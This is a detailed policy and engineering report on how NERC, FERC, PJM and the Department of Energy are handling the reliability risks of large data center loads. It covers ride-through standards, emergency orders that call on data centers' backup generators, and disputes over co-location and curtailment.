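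NERC had already set a target of the end of 2026, but FERC said it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". It used section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order a standard on a particular subject. FERC did not dictate what the standards should contain, and it let NERC submit them in phases. Once FERC approves a standard, either NERC or FERC can enforce it.

### Which data centers would have to register

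In April, NERC proposed registering sites that have at least 20 MW of demand, connect at 60 kV or above, and contain more than 1 MW of computing equipment. After comments, it published a revised draft on August 19 that created two categories, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator (NERC, 2026). *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) gives the new threshold as 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or above.

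The draft covers sites used mainly for computing, including AI, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software services. A site can include several buildings and draw power at several points, so dividing a campus among substations would not by itself avoid registration.

It is unclear how many of the sites in the Virginia events would have to register. The load points that dropped in July 2024 lost an average of about 25 MW each, which is below the threshold, but one site may have had several load points, and some load points may have lost only part of their demand. A cluster of many sites below the threshold could still disconnect together without any of them having to register.

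The grid operator MISO has proposed its own requirements. It would define a large load as one above 50 MW, and a computational load as a large load with at least 25 MW of computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

### What the first standards would require

The August drafts, listed in NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026), included three new standards and revisions to two existing ones on connecting facilities to the grid. Meier describes the new ones:

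| Draft standard | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| CLO-001: connection, studies and models | Utilities set connection requirements, and planners study each new or substantially changed site. Owners supply data on tripping, ride-through, recovery and type of computing, and update it at least every 13 months. |
| CLO-002: operating data and communication | Owners and operators give grid operators the data they specify. Grid operators and data centers keep a working voice link, and data centers follow operating instructions. |
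| CLO-003: protection and monitoring | Owners record what their breakers do and have a process for setting protective equipment. Whoever owns the main transformer records faults and slower disturbances there. |

Several of these would make advice from the May alert mandatory, and for the first time they would apply to data centers as well as utilities. The duty to follow operating instructions may be the most important, because in a shortage a grid operator could give orders directly to a registered data center instead of relying on the terms of its utility contract.

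The three draft standards would not have kept the 3,800 MW connected on July 22, 2026, because none of them sets a voltage dip that a data center must withstand. Under the drafts, PJM and Dominion would have had data on each site's trip settings beforehand and detailed recordings afterward. They could perhaps have predicted the size of the loss and reduced it by limiting demand in the area.

NERC left this out deliberately. Meier says the first phase focused on processes that NERC could complete in 2026 and avoided technical details that were still changing or might need to differ by region. According to Climate Solutions Law, NERC also wanted a "bridge standard" to address the most urgent issues without reopening many existing standards at once. This approach made the deadline achievable, but it postponed the measure most directly aimed at load transfers.

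### The ride-through requirements NERC is considering

A NERC working group had already drafted a white paper on how large loads should behave during a disturbance. The draft, open for comment until August 28, makes eight recommendations. It would adopt the Texas voltage limits nationwide, with some modifications, and set separate frequency limits for each interconnection.

The distinction makes physical sense. A nearby fault causes a similar voltage dip on any grid, and data centers use similar equipment everywhere, but frequency is less stable on a small grid such as Texas's.

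The Texas voltage limits would have covered the 2024 Virginia faults. Even at the lowest voltages, a site must withstand a fault more than twice as long as those were. Texas also restricts counting dips, so a cluster of sites that met the rule should have stayed on through the whole sequence. Henry adds that the white paper covers the return to normal operation, so that demand does not come back too fast.

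In August, the working group was preparing a formal request for a standard on these subjects. The request also covers how quickly frequency may change before a site can disconnect, how much current sites may draw during a dip, and how to treat cooling equipment. If a data center shares a connection with a power plant, the standard would have to coordinate their separate ride-through requirements.

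Lauby expects the second phase to begin in 2027. The working group also planned to request two other standards. One would require data centers to report unexpected disconnections and to find and fix their causes. The other would require planners to study the loss and reconnection of whole clusters. Meier warned that the start of these two projects was uncertain because NERC plans to retire the committee that oversees such work. The working group referred cybersecurity to a separate group.

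### The November filings

The first standards passed their final ballot by mid-October, with the threshold still at 50 MW and 100 kV (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They then went to NERC's board (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*).

In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC on computational loads, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). Under the July order, NERC had to seek approval for the standards, their definitions and the registration rules. A registered data center would have to comply with the standards only after FERC approves them and any phase-in period ends. Meier advised companies in Texas to prepare for compliance to become mandatory in 2027.

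PJM's proposal covers its own region. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that the grid operator had been considering ride-through standards since the July transfer. If FERC accepts binding ride-through limits for PJM, Northern Virginia could have them before a national standard exists.

### Objections and replies

Registration would subject technology companies to a kind of regulation most have never faced. The law firm Steptoe, in *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, warned developers of the compliance burden and a "substantial" risk of FERC enforcement. Civil penalties under the Federal Power Act can exceed $1 million per violation per day. NERC's revised draft partly addresses this concern by exempting sites between 20 and 50 MW. The first standards also let utilities and planners design many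 of their own procedures.

Utilities have a different difficulty, which is that they would have to study and coordinate equipment that belongs to their customers. The May questionnaire asked whether this work depended on an outside company. Requiring data centers to supply the information should help, since utilities would no longer depend on their customers' goodwill to get it.

**Existing equipment.** As in Texas, some existing sites could not comply without new hardware. The request for a ride-through standard therefore calls for different requirements and start dates for sites that are already running or have signed connection agreements. This protects owners who built to the old expectations. But if the exemptions are as broad as in Texas, the standard would do little about the clusters that have already caused problems.

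Data center owners switch to batteries early to protect their servers. A ride-through rule need not put the servers at risk if it lets them run briefly on batteries and requires the site to return to grid power quickly. A presentation at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) described this approach, in which the site stays on the grid as much as possible, restores its demand soon after a short interruption, and uses backup power in the traditional way only during a long one. Cryptocurrency mines without batteries could not use this approach.

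**Jurisdiction.** In Texas, opponents argued that state law did not let ERCOT regulate companies that only buy electricity. NERC has a stronger position because section 215 covers "users" of the high-voltage grid as well as its owners and operators, and a large data center connected at 100 kV is a user in the ordinary sense. But states regulate retail service, and ESIG's *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* calls it unresolved whether FERC, NERC, states, grid operators or utilities have authority over the standards for connecting large loads. Disputes are therefore more likely over connection terms than over NERC's power to set any reliability rules for these sites.

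### The precedent of wind and solar

NERC has already dealt with the wind and solar problem that PJM's Bernabeu compared to the Virginia transfers. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC analyzed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which these plants unexpectedly cut their output by a total of nearly 15,000 MW. About two thirds of that loss occurred between 2020 and 2024, so the problem grew even after engineers had identified it. Planners' models had not shown how poorly the plants would perform.

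The average loss in those disturbances was about 1,500 MW, the same as in each of the first two Virginia transfers and far less than in the third.

| Step | Wind, solar and batteries | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the events NERC reviewed | 2016 | 2024 |
| FERC orders standards | 2023 | July 2026 |
| Registration rules | Approved June 2024 | Revised draft August 2026 |
| Level 3 alert | May 2025 | May 2026 |
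| Ride-through standard | Approved July 2025 | Drafting expected in 2027 |

The dates for inverters come partly from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (2025) and Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*. FERC let NERC submit the inverter standards in three batches because of the amount of work involved, and NERC filed the second in November 2025, according to FERC (2026). Smaller inverter plants must register if they have a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) and connect at 60 kV or higher. NERC's April draft for data centers used almost the same threshold, but the later draft would exempt a 45 MW data center from duties that a wind farm half its size has to meet.

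NERC has moved faster on data centers than it did on inverters. Nine years passed between the first inverter disturbance in its analysis and the approval of a ride-through standard. The first data center standards were ready for a final vote a little over two years after the July 2024 event.

Construction is moving quickly, and data centers that sign connection agreements before the ride-through standard takes effect may fall under its less strict terms for existing sites. ESIG's *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements* warns that applying requirements to wind and solar plants after they had connected was expensive and technically difficult. Utilities can avoid some of that problem by putting ride-through limits into new agreements now, as Dominion has done.

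## The emergencies of January and July 2026: calling on backup generators

When a data center switches to its own generators, its computers keep running, and the grid power it was using can keep other customers connected during a shortage. At least eight times between January and September 2026, the US Department of Energy issued an order authorizing a grid operator or utility to require such a switch. PJM came close to using this authority on July 2, but no operator appears to have moved a data center onto its generators under any of the eight orders.

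### From paid reductions to outages

PJM takes measures in a set order during a shortage. The table follows PJM's *A Reliability Framework for Rapid Large Load Growth* (2026) but leaves out a step that PJM had only proposed.

| Step | What happens | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emergency load management | Customers reduce demand in return for payment | 1 |
| Emergency load management | A second group of paid customers switches to its own generators | 2 |
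| Maximum generation emergency | Power plants go to their emergency limits, and PJM seeks voluntary reductions | 2 |
| Curtailment of nonessential building load | Buildings switch off what they can spare | 2 or 3 |
| Deploy all resources | Every available plant starts up and every paid customer cuts at once | 2 |
| Emergency use of backup generators | Data centers move to their own generators | 3 |
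| Voltage reduction | Utilities slightly lower the voltage they supply | 3 |
| Manual load dump | Utilities disconnect customers | 3 |

PJM can take several steps at once if conditions worsen quickly. The paid customers get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, depending on their contracts. The second group has generators whose permits allow them to run only after PJM declares a level 2 alert (Baker, 2026, *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*).

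The backup-generator step was new in 2026, and PJM can use it only while a federal emergency order is in force. PJM (2026) set out the procedure in a June revision of its emergency manual. PJM first issues a warning with the number of megawatts it expects to need from each area. If the shortage gets worse, it issues an "action" and declares a level 3 alert at the same time. The data centers then have 15 minutes to switch to their backup generators.

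PJM calls the owners of the transmission lines, who contact local utilities, who contact their data center customers. The 15-minute deadline leaves little time for all these steps. In January, the transmission owners asked that customers be contacted through their usual account representatives, according to PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026).

PJM saves voltage reduction for later because the relief is available almost instantly and so counts toward its reserves. Lower voltage makes many heaters and older lights draw less power, but it does little at a data center, whose power supplies keep drawing the same power. As data centers become a larger share of demand, the same voltage reduction will cut demand by a smaller percentage.

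### The January orders

On January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to be ready to make data centers' backup generation available, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026). Wright's authority came from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the department require almost any temporary change to how the US electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*.

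The Department of Energy first gave authority over backup generators to ERCOT, from January 24 to January 27, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). On January 26, it gave the same authority to Duke Energy in the Carolinas, until January 30, and to PJM, whose order it later extended to February 2. PJM also had a separate order covering ordinary power plants, which it could use well before a level 3 alert.

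The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) allowed PJM to call on backup generators only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 alert. The order exempted generators serving critical needs, such as hospitals, 911 call centers, air traffic control, water treatment and gas pipelines. Owners still had to monitor and report their emissions as far as feasible, and to pay any fees for the extra pollution. PJM had to send the department a list of the generators within a day of calling on them. Owners could seek to recover their costs, but a generator covered by the order could not count as capacity.

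PJM told data centers on January 29 that it expected to get through the cold without using the procedure. None of the three operators appears to have reported using it, and nobody has published how many megawatts of backup generation ran. Backup generators did run in Florida in February under three other emergency orders, according to the American Public Power Association, but it is unclear whether any were at data centers.

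During the storm on January 25, PJM asked customers who are paid to reduce their electricity use to do so in the areas served by BGE (Baltimore), Pepco (Washington and its suburbs) and Dominion. PJM's independent market monitor found that they delivered about half of the reductions, while PJM put the figure at about 100 percent, according to Monitoring Analytics' *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026). If the monitor is right, PJM could reach the backup-generator step sooner than its plans assume.

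### July 2 and 3

PJM came closer to using the generators in the summer. It had already obtained authority to call on them for three days in May, when a heat wave arrived while many plants and lines were down for seasonal maintenance. Such overlaps may become more common. Souder (2026) explains in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that data centers are reducing the spring and autumn lull in demand that PJM relies on for maintenance.

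PJM applied again on June 27, and the new order took effect just before midnight on June 30. By the afternoon of July 2, the demand-weighted average temperature across PJM had reached a record 97°F. Breakdowns had taken about 18,100 MW of generation out of service, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800 MW, according to Hanson's *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (2026). Some plants tripped around 5 p.m., as demand neared its peak.

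The timeline below combines Baker's account with the log that PJM (2026) keeps of its emergency messages.

| Time, July 2 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:30 and 12:30 | PJM notifies customers on 120 and 60 minutes' notice to reduce demand by 13:30 |
| 15:45 and 16:45 | PJM notifies customers on 30 minutes' notice, first in the east and then in the west |
| 17:00 | PJM declares a level 2 alert and calls on the second group of paid customers |
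| 17:18 | Maximum generation emergency begins in the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion areas |
| 17:32 | PJM issues the backup-generator warning for the same areas |
| 17:36 | PJM deploys all resources in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion areas |
| 17:55 | Actual demand peaks at 162,713 MW |
| 20:20 | The backup-generator warning ends |
| 21:30 | The last paid reductions end |

Only 32 minutes passed between the level 2 alert and the warning to prepare data centers. Most of the second group of customers paid to cut demand had not yet reached their deadlines of 18:00 and 19:00. The instruction at 17:36 required those in the three worst-affected areas to cut immediately.

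On July 3, PJM started earlier, declaring level 2 at 14:00. It issued a second backup-generator warning, for Dominion alone, from 17:22 to 19:50. Neither warning led to an instruction to switch to backup generators.

Power plants did use their companion order. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that 94 generating units with a combined capacity of about 3,250 MW ran beyond their permit limits during the heat wave.

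On July 3, the Department of Energy extended PJM's authority to call on backup generators. Its order, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), says conditions the evening before had "nearly compelled" PJM to use that authority. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026) disputes that the grid was in trouble. By its analysis, PJM had about 6,500 MW more operating reserves than it needed in the hottest hours, and reserves never fell below 155 percent of the requirement. The association represents customers who object to paying scarcity prices.

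Both accounts could be right. PJM classed the two warnings under transmission security in its log, and Dajewski reports that limits on power flowing into the BGE, Pepco and Dominion areas forced PJM to take emergency steps. Spare generation in Ohio or Illinois does not help Northern Virginia if the lines between them are full. The backup generators at Virginia's data centers are on the receiving side of those lines, so they are more valuable than one would expect from a region-wide reserve figure.

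**How much demand fell.** The usual figures for the paid reductions, 6,113 MW on July 2 and 5,037 MW on July 3, are forecasts. The companies that sign up customers told PJM how much they expected to cut, and PJM averaged those amounts from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. Meter data were due by September 14, but PJM does not appear to have published the result. PJM (2025) found that expected reductions exceeded actual ones the summer before.

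This uncertainty also affects the demand record that PJM announced for July 2. Its figure of 168,158 MW is an estimate of what customers would have used without the reductions. Subtracting the forecast reduction of 6,113 MW leaves 162,045 MW, close to the actual peak, so PJM probably added the whole forecast. If customers delivered only half of it, the peak without reductions would have been about 165,100 MW, just under the 2006 record of 165,563 MW.

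PJM has not published how much of the reduction came from data centers, but its registrations suggest that those in Dominion's area contributed little. In February, the *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2026) listed 8,821 MW of paid reductions available from 20,883 locations across PJM. Customers of all kinds in Dominion's area accounted for 779 MW of that, while the two data center clusters there can draw more than 6,000 MW. Customers register anew each year, so the area's total may have been higher in July, but it would have had to be several times larger to include most of the data center load.

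### A tool for the coming winter

The department issued another order for PJM on July 14, before a second heat wave, but PJM never went beyond level 1 during that heat wave. The American Public Power Association reports that the department gave PJM the authority again on September 1. Duke received it on September 3.

NERC included the authority in its winter assessment in November 2026. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that NERC advised operators in areas with large loads that they can ask the department for permission to move those customers to backup generators as a last resort. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, expected operators to "need everything in their tool kit", including emergency requests. NERC put no region at high risk, although it expected demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed. Operators still have to apply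 for each emergency, and the authority lapses after a few days unless they renew it.

### How much help the generators could give

The January order refers to "tens of gigawatts" of largely untapped backup generation nationwide. The grid would gain less than that, because a site cannot free more power than it is drawing. EconoTimes' *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026) reports that about 11,000 MW of data center load was connected to PJM in mid-October. Switching half of that load to backup generators would free 5,500 MW, nearly as much as all the paid reductions PJM expected on July 2. But sites that already use their generators to provide demand response would have switched earlier in the sequence, so PJM could not count their reductions twice.

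Nobody has published how much data center load could switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM relies on transmission owners to report the amount in each emergency. Duquesne Light, a transmission owner in Pittsburgh, commented on the June draft that it was unclear which large loads the procedure covered, and asked for a table of megawatts for each owner. PJM declined to provide one because the amounts would change with each event. It said it would take "large load" to mean data centers until NERC settled on a definition. In August, PJM proposed a registry that would record each site's backup generation and fuel.

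The Northern Virginia transfers are the best evidence that the backup equipment works. In July 2024, most of the lost load stayed on backup power for hours. The larger transfer on July 22, 2026 ended within half an hour, so it provides little evidence of how the equipment would perform in a long emergency.

The July 2 warning lasted less than three hours, which a site with working generators and full tanks should manage easily. A winter storm is harder because the emergency can last for days and ice may delay fuel trucks and repair crews. Neither the January order nor the July 3 order provides for refueling or maintenance.

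Most backup generators burn diesel, and their air permits usually restrict when and how long they may run. A 202(c) order requires them to run in an emergency despite those limits. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the January orders put reliability ahead of air pollution rules and could have exposed communities to dangerous emissions. Wright has played down the pollution. In Northern Virginia, hundreds of megawatts of diesel engines could start within a few miles of one another on a hot evening, when the air may already be bad. Restricting the order to the last moments before an outage keeps the running hours short, but it also prevents PJM from using the generators earlier to avoid reaching that point.

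The June draft gives sites 15 minutes to switch to backup generators but does not stagger the switches, so load on the grid could drop suddenly. If PJM ordered 3,000 MW to switch and the sites did so evenly over the 15 minutes, demand would fall by 200 MW a minute, which dispatchers could follow. If all the sites switched at once, the drop would match the first wave on July 22.

Dispatchers would at least expect a switch to backup generators that had been ordered, and in a shortage they would welcome the freed power. Voltage could still overshoot, as it did that day. PJM could reduce the risk by giving each site its own time slot. The June draft already staggers reconnection by returning load in steps.

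Edits to the draft also appear to have changed who takes data centers off the grid. Under the earlier wording, utilities would disconnect them, remotely where possible and otherwise by sending staff. Under the later wording, utilities would help the sites move to their own generators. This is safer for a data center, which can check that its generators are running before it leaves the grid. But it makes PJM depend on hundreds of separate decisions in the last minutes before an outage.

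### Why data centers fit badly into rotating outages

If the backup generators do not free enough power, utilities start rotating outages among local distribution lines, which do not serve data centers that have their own transmission connections.

A large data center is hard to include in rotating outages because of its size. If a typical local line carries 10 MW, a 300 MW data center uses as much power as 30 of them. A utility that needs to shed 50 MW can disconnect five local lines, but disconnecting the data center would shed six times as much as needed. When its turn ended, all 300 MW could come back at once, when the grid had almost nothing to spare. Some data centers also need staff to reconnect them by hand, so they could not reliably return on the utility's schedule.

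Utilities can also have difficulty knowing which services they would be switching off. One building may run both video games and the software of a 911 center, and the utility sees only the total power. The federal orders exempt generators that serve critical needs, but someone has to identify those generators before the emergency begins.

These problems matter less if the site has working generators, since it can stay off the grid until the shortage ends. Utilities could then disconnect it first and leave it out of the rotation. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires utilities to have procedures for curtailing new large sites during outages. In PJM's region, states have authority over how utilities curtail retail customers, and Advanced Energy United reports that PJM left it to the states to write such requirements into utility tariffs. Where a state has not done so and no federal order is in force,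 a utility may have no way to make data centers disconnect first.

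## PJM: disputes over who may connect and who is cut first

In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a plan under which new data centers would cut their demand before other customers in a shortage, unless they had arranged for new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. By then, FERC had also spent two years on a related dispute over data centers that connect directly to a power plant.

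Both disputes are about who bears a shortage of capacity, meaning the generation or dependable demand reduction that PJM buys in advance at auction. In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW for the year starting in June 2028. The investment analyst Gayed (2026) reports in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* that this was 6,831 MW, or 4.7 percent, below PJM's reliability requirement. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 MW of the total.

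### Amazon at the Susquehanna nuclear plant

In March 2024, Talen Energy, the main owner of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, sold Amazon a data center campus next to the plant for $650 million. Talen agreed to supply the campus with up to 960 MW directly from the plant. This arrangement, called co-location, appeals to data center developers because the power already exists and needs no new long-distance lines, and it gives the plant's owner a customer for decades.

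PJM had already allowed 300 MW of demand at the site. In June 2024, it asked FERC to accept an amended connection agreement that raised the limit to 480 MW.

Two large utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected. Utilities charge for the transmission network according to each customer's share of demand at the yearly peak. Power that goes directly from a plant to a neighboring data center is not counted in that peak, so other customers would have to cover the data center's share. The two utilities estimated that this would shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers, but Susquehanna disputed that figure, according to Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan*.

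A co-located data center also depends on the grid for a steady frequency, which other plants' reserves maintain. After a regional blackout, it would rely on black start service from plants that can restart without outside power. PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the market for abuses, said the "core benefit" of co-location was to avoid regulation and the charges that come with it.

FERC rejected the amended agreement on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. It found that PJM had not shown that anything particular to Susquehanna required departing from the standard connection agreement. The decision did not settle whether co-location was acceptable or what a co-located site should pay.

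Talen and Amazon changed their arrangement in June 2025. Under the new contract, Talen sells Amazon up to 1,920 MW and delivers it over the grid, so the data centers become ordinary transmission customers.

### FERC's December 2025 order

FERC opened a wider review of co-location in February 2025. It combined the review with a complaint against PJM by Constellation Energy, the largest US owner of nuclear plants. PJM answered with eight possible ways to serve a co-located site, but supported only five.

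FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings* (2025), issued on December 18, found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable, which is the legal test for ordering a change. The rules were so unclear that utilities within PJM had treated similar projects differently, which supported the generators' complaint. But co-located sites could benefit from frequency regulation and black start without helping to pay for them, which supported the utilities.

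FERC was less convinced that co-location is to blame for high power prices. A new 500 MW data center uses 500 MW of supply wherever it connects, but one next to an existing plant can start drawing power sooner, before PJM's auctions have had time to attract replacement supply.

FERC told PJM to offer co-located sites a choice of services. A site that wants none of them must cut itself off from PJM's network entirely, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) explains.

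Under network service, which is the ordinary, firm kind, PJM plans for the site's whole demand, even if the neighboring power plant normally meets most of it. The site's transmission charge also reflects its whole demand.

Interim network service is for sites that can't get ordinary network service until the utility finishes new lines or substations. The site pays the full transmission rate but no capacity charge, and it agrees to reduce its demand before an emergency begins, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. The site moves to ordinary network service once the upgrades are running.

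With firm contract demand, a site reserves a fixed number of megawatts and installs equipment that stops it from drawing more. Non-firm contract demand also has a limit, but the grid supplies the power only if the lines have room and there is no emergency. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* notes that PJM does not plan capacity for non-firm demand, so the site pays no capacity charge.

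### One 500 MW site under each service

The table uses a hypothetical data center that draws 500 MW. A neighboring plant normally supplies 400 MW, and the site needs the other 100 MW from the grid. The table assumes that the site reserves exactly 100 MW under either kind of contract demand. The last column applies the July 2026 auction price of $325 per megawatt per day and ignores reserve margins.

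| Service | Grid supply if the plant fails on a normal day | Grid supply if the plant fails in a shortage | Capacity planned for the site | Rough capacity cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 MW | 500 MW, unless utilities are disconnecting customers | 500 MW | $59 million |
| Interim network | Up to 500 MW, if the lines can carry it | Whatever PJM can spare, possibly none | None | None |
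| Firm contract demand | 100 MW | 100 MW, unless utilities are disconnecting customers | 100 MW | $12 million |
| Non-firm contract demand | Up to 100 MW, if the lines have room | None | None | None |

Firm contract demand saves the site about $47 million a year in capacity charges compared with network service. In return, the site must handle the loss of 400 MW whenever the plant fails, by starting its own generators or shutting down computers.

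When the plant trips, the grid loses 400 MW of generation, and the data center's protection must remove 400 MW of demand at almost the same moment. If the protection fails, the grid must supply 400 MW that nobody planned for. The opposite problem can also happen if a voltage dip makes the data center switch to its batteries, as in Northern Virginia. The plant then keeps running, and 400 MW of unused power flows onto the surrounding lines.

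A site could also try to save money by paying for firm service only in years when capacity is cheap. FERC therefore required an "anti-toggling" rule, which the law firm Willkie (2026) describes as a bar on switching between firm and non-firm service to exploit the capacity market. Without such a rule, PJM could not know how much capacity to buy.

### The June 2026 rehearing order

The utilities Exelon and FirstEnergy asked FERC to reconsider its decision, and a group of industrial customers asked it to clarify or reconsider. On June 18, 2026, FERC upheld most of the decision. Its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) also set certain rates and terms for the three new services and gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to write them into the tariff, the rulebook that FERC enforces.

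FERC reversed the part of its December order that had required customers with generators on their own premises, behind the utility's meter, to take full network service. Troutman Energy Report (2026) explains that FERC accepted that these customers can limit their use of the grid just as co-located ones can, so denying them an alternative was unreasonable. Commissioner Judy Chang remained concerned about costs shifting to other customers.

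FERC held firm on how utilities count demand from customers with their own generators. PJM's older rules let a utility subtract the output of a customer's generator when calculating the utility's share of transmission costs. A 500 MW site with a 450 MW generator could therefore count as 50 MW. But PJM still had to serve all 500 MW if the generator broke down, and it had not planned lines or capacity for the full load. Commissioners considered the rule dangerous for large customers but suitable for small ones, so they kept it for sites below a threshold, which National Law Review gives as 50 MW. They also allowed a three-year transition and exemptions for some existing contracts.

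The result is a workable bargain for co-located sites, in which a customer that needs less from the grid pays less and accepts the consequences. Most large data centers, however, have no power plant beside them, and PJM aimed its curtailment plan at those.

### From "non-capacity-backed load" to a new service

PJM first proposed a similar bargain for ordinary grid customers, called "non-capacity-backed load", in August 2025. PJM would not buy capacity for certain new large sites, and those sites would have to reduce their demand when supply was short. Sites could volunteer, but if too few did, PJM would assign the status to others.

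Data center companies objected that PJM had no authority to impose a lower class of service on a utility's customers, and that it was unfair to single them out. PJM dropped the compulsory version that autumn. Its members voted on a dozen competing proposals in November 2025, but none won enough support. In January 2026, PJM's board decided on its own to revive the idea under the name "connect and manage".

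In a November 2025 complaint, the market monitor instead asked FERC to establish that PJM can make large loads wait until there is enough capacity to serve them reliably. This would protect existing customers without anyone having to decide whom to cut in an emergency. But a data center might stand idle for years to avoid a shortage of a few hours that its backup generators could have covered.

FERC denied the complaint. RTO Insider reports that the commissioners were already considering the issues in other proceedings and expected further proposals from PJM. Some parties who agreed that data center growth threatened reliability and affordability had asked FERC to deny the complaint. The denial therefore left open whether PJM should be able to make loads wait.

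PJM's board set out its own curtailment plan in July 2026, along with a special purchase of new generation, according to *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026). PJM filed the curtailment plan with FERC on August 13 as the Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

### Who would have been cut, and when

The plan applied to "New Large Loads", which PJM (2026) defined mainly as sites of at least 50 MW that enter service after June 1, 2027. A smaller site that grew past 50 MW after that date would also count. Read literally, the definition excluded growth at sites that had already reached 50 MW, which would have favored companies with established campuses.

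PJM would have used the service only in years when new large loads without matching capacity left the region short of its reliability requirement. Even then, it would have done so only if there were signs that supply might not cover the required reserves, or that power flows might exceed the limits that prevent cascading outages.

The plan would have required new large loads to reduce demand first in an emergency, before customers who are paid to do so. If it had applied on July 2, 2026, a new data center without its own capacity would have had to cut its demand by early afternoon, instead of only receiving a warning hours later. It could have kept computing on backup generators and might have received a credit for the reduction.

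Being first in line for cuts would have required data centers to respond much more often. They would have had to act in every shortage serious enough for PJM to call on paid customers, while a site called on just before forced outages may never have to act.

**How utilities would share a reduction.** Each year, PJM would have calculated the largest reduction available across the region and in each utility's area, counting only new large loads that lacked enough capacity of their own. In an emergency, it would have told the utilities in the affected areas how many megawatts to cut. The utilities would have arranged the cuts at individual sites under state rules.

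Suppose one area has 600 MW of such load, another has 200 MW, and PJM needs 400 MW. Under a proportional split, the first area would cut 300 MW and the second 100 MW. But if the lines into the first area were full, a cut in the second would not help, and the first would have to provide all 400 MW. The July heat wave caused this kind of bottleneck around Baltimore, Washington and Northern Virginia.

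A data center would have been exempt from the cuts to the extent that it brought new capacity, either its own or a power company's under contract. PJM would have counted only the capacity it expected to be available when the system was short. For example, if PJM credited a new 300 MW power plant at 75 percent, the plant would cover 225 MW of a 500 MW data center and leave 275 MW exposed to cuts. The exemption would have begun only after the new capacity won a place in one of PJM's auctions. Instead of bringing new capacity, a data center could have received a share of the generation from the special purchase.

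A contract for power from an existing plant would not have qualified for the exemption. In October 2026, Google signed a 20-year deal for 890 MW that Constellation will add by upgrading 11 nuclear units, and a separate 15-year deal for 2,700 MW from plants already running. The upgrades are the kind of addition PJM wanted, but the larger deal gives the region no extra power. The first upgrade is due by 2028 and all 890 MW by the end of 2032, so even buyers willing to contract for new capacity may wait several years for an exemption.

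PJM also wanted to stop buying capacity for new large loads that did not bring their own, starting with the auction for 2029–30. The *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presents this as a way to keep those loads from raising costs for everyone else. PJM noted that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and 33 other data center companies had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need.

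### Why FERC rejected the plan

FERC's main objection was about jurisdiction. The Federal Power Act leaves regulation of retail sales (sales to the customers who use the power) to the states, and most data centers buy at retail. Gayed quotes the commissioners' finding that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

PJM had tried to avoid this problem. It would have told only utilities how many megawatts it needed, and states would have decided how to carry out those instructions. But the plan also specified which class of customer had to provide the megawatts. By contrast, PJM's existing emergency rules let it order utilities to disconnect customers, and the utilities choose which ones under state rules.

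According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the commissioners wrote that the law leaves "any other sale", most notably retail sales, to the states. That language echoes a 2016 Supreme Court decision that let FERC set payments for demand reductions that customers voluntarily offer in wholesale markets. The law treats compulsory cuts differently from these voluntary reductions, though both may have the same effect on the grid.

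Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. Two identical 100 MW data centers on the same street could have received different treatment because one opened in May 2027 and the other in July. PJM argued that newcomers were a separate class because their arrival would cause the shortage, and that they could avoid the cuts by bringing capacity. The first argument is weaker than it looks, since every customer using power in the peak hour contributes to a shortage. PJM's better point was that developers planning a site today have a choice that existing customers never had.

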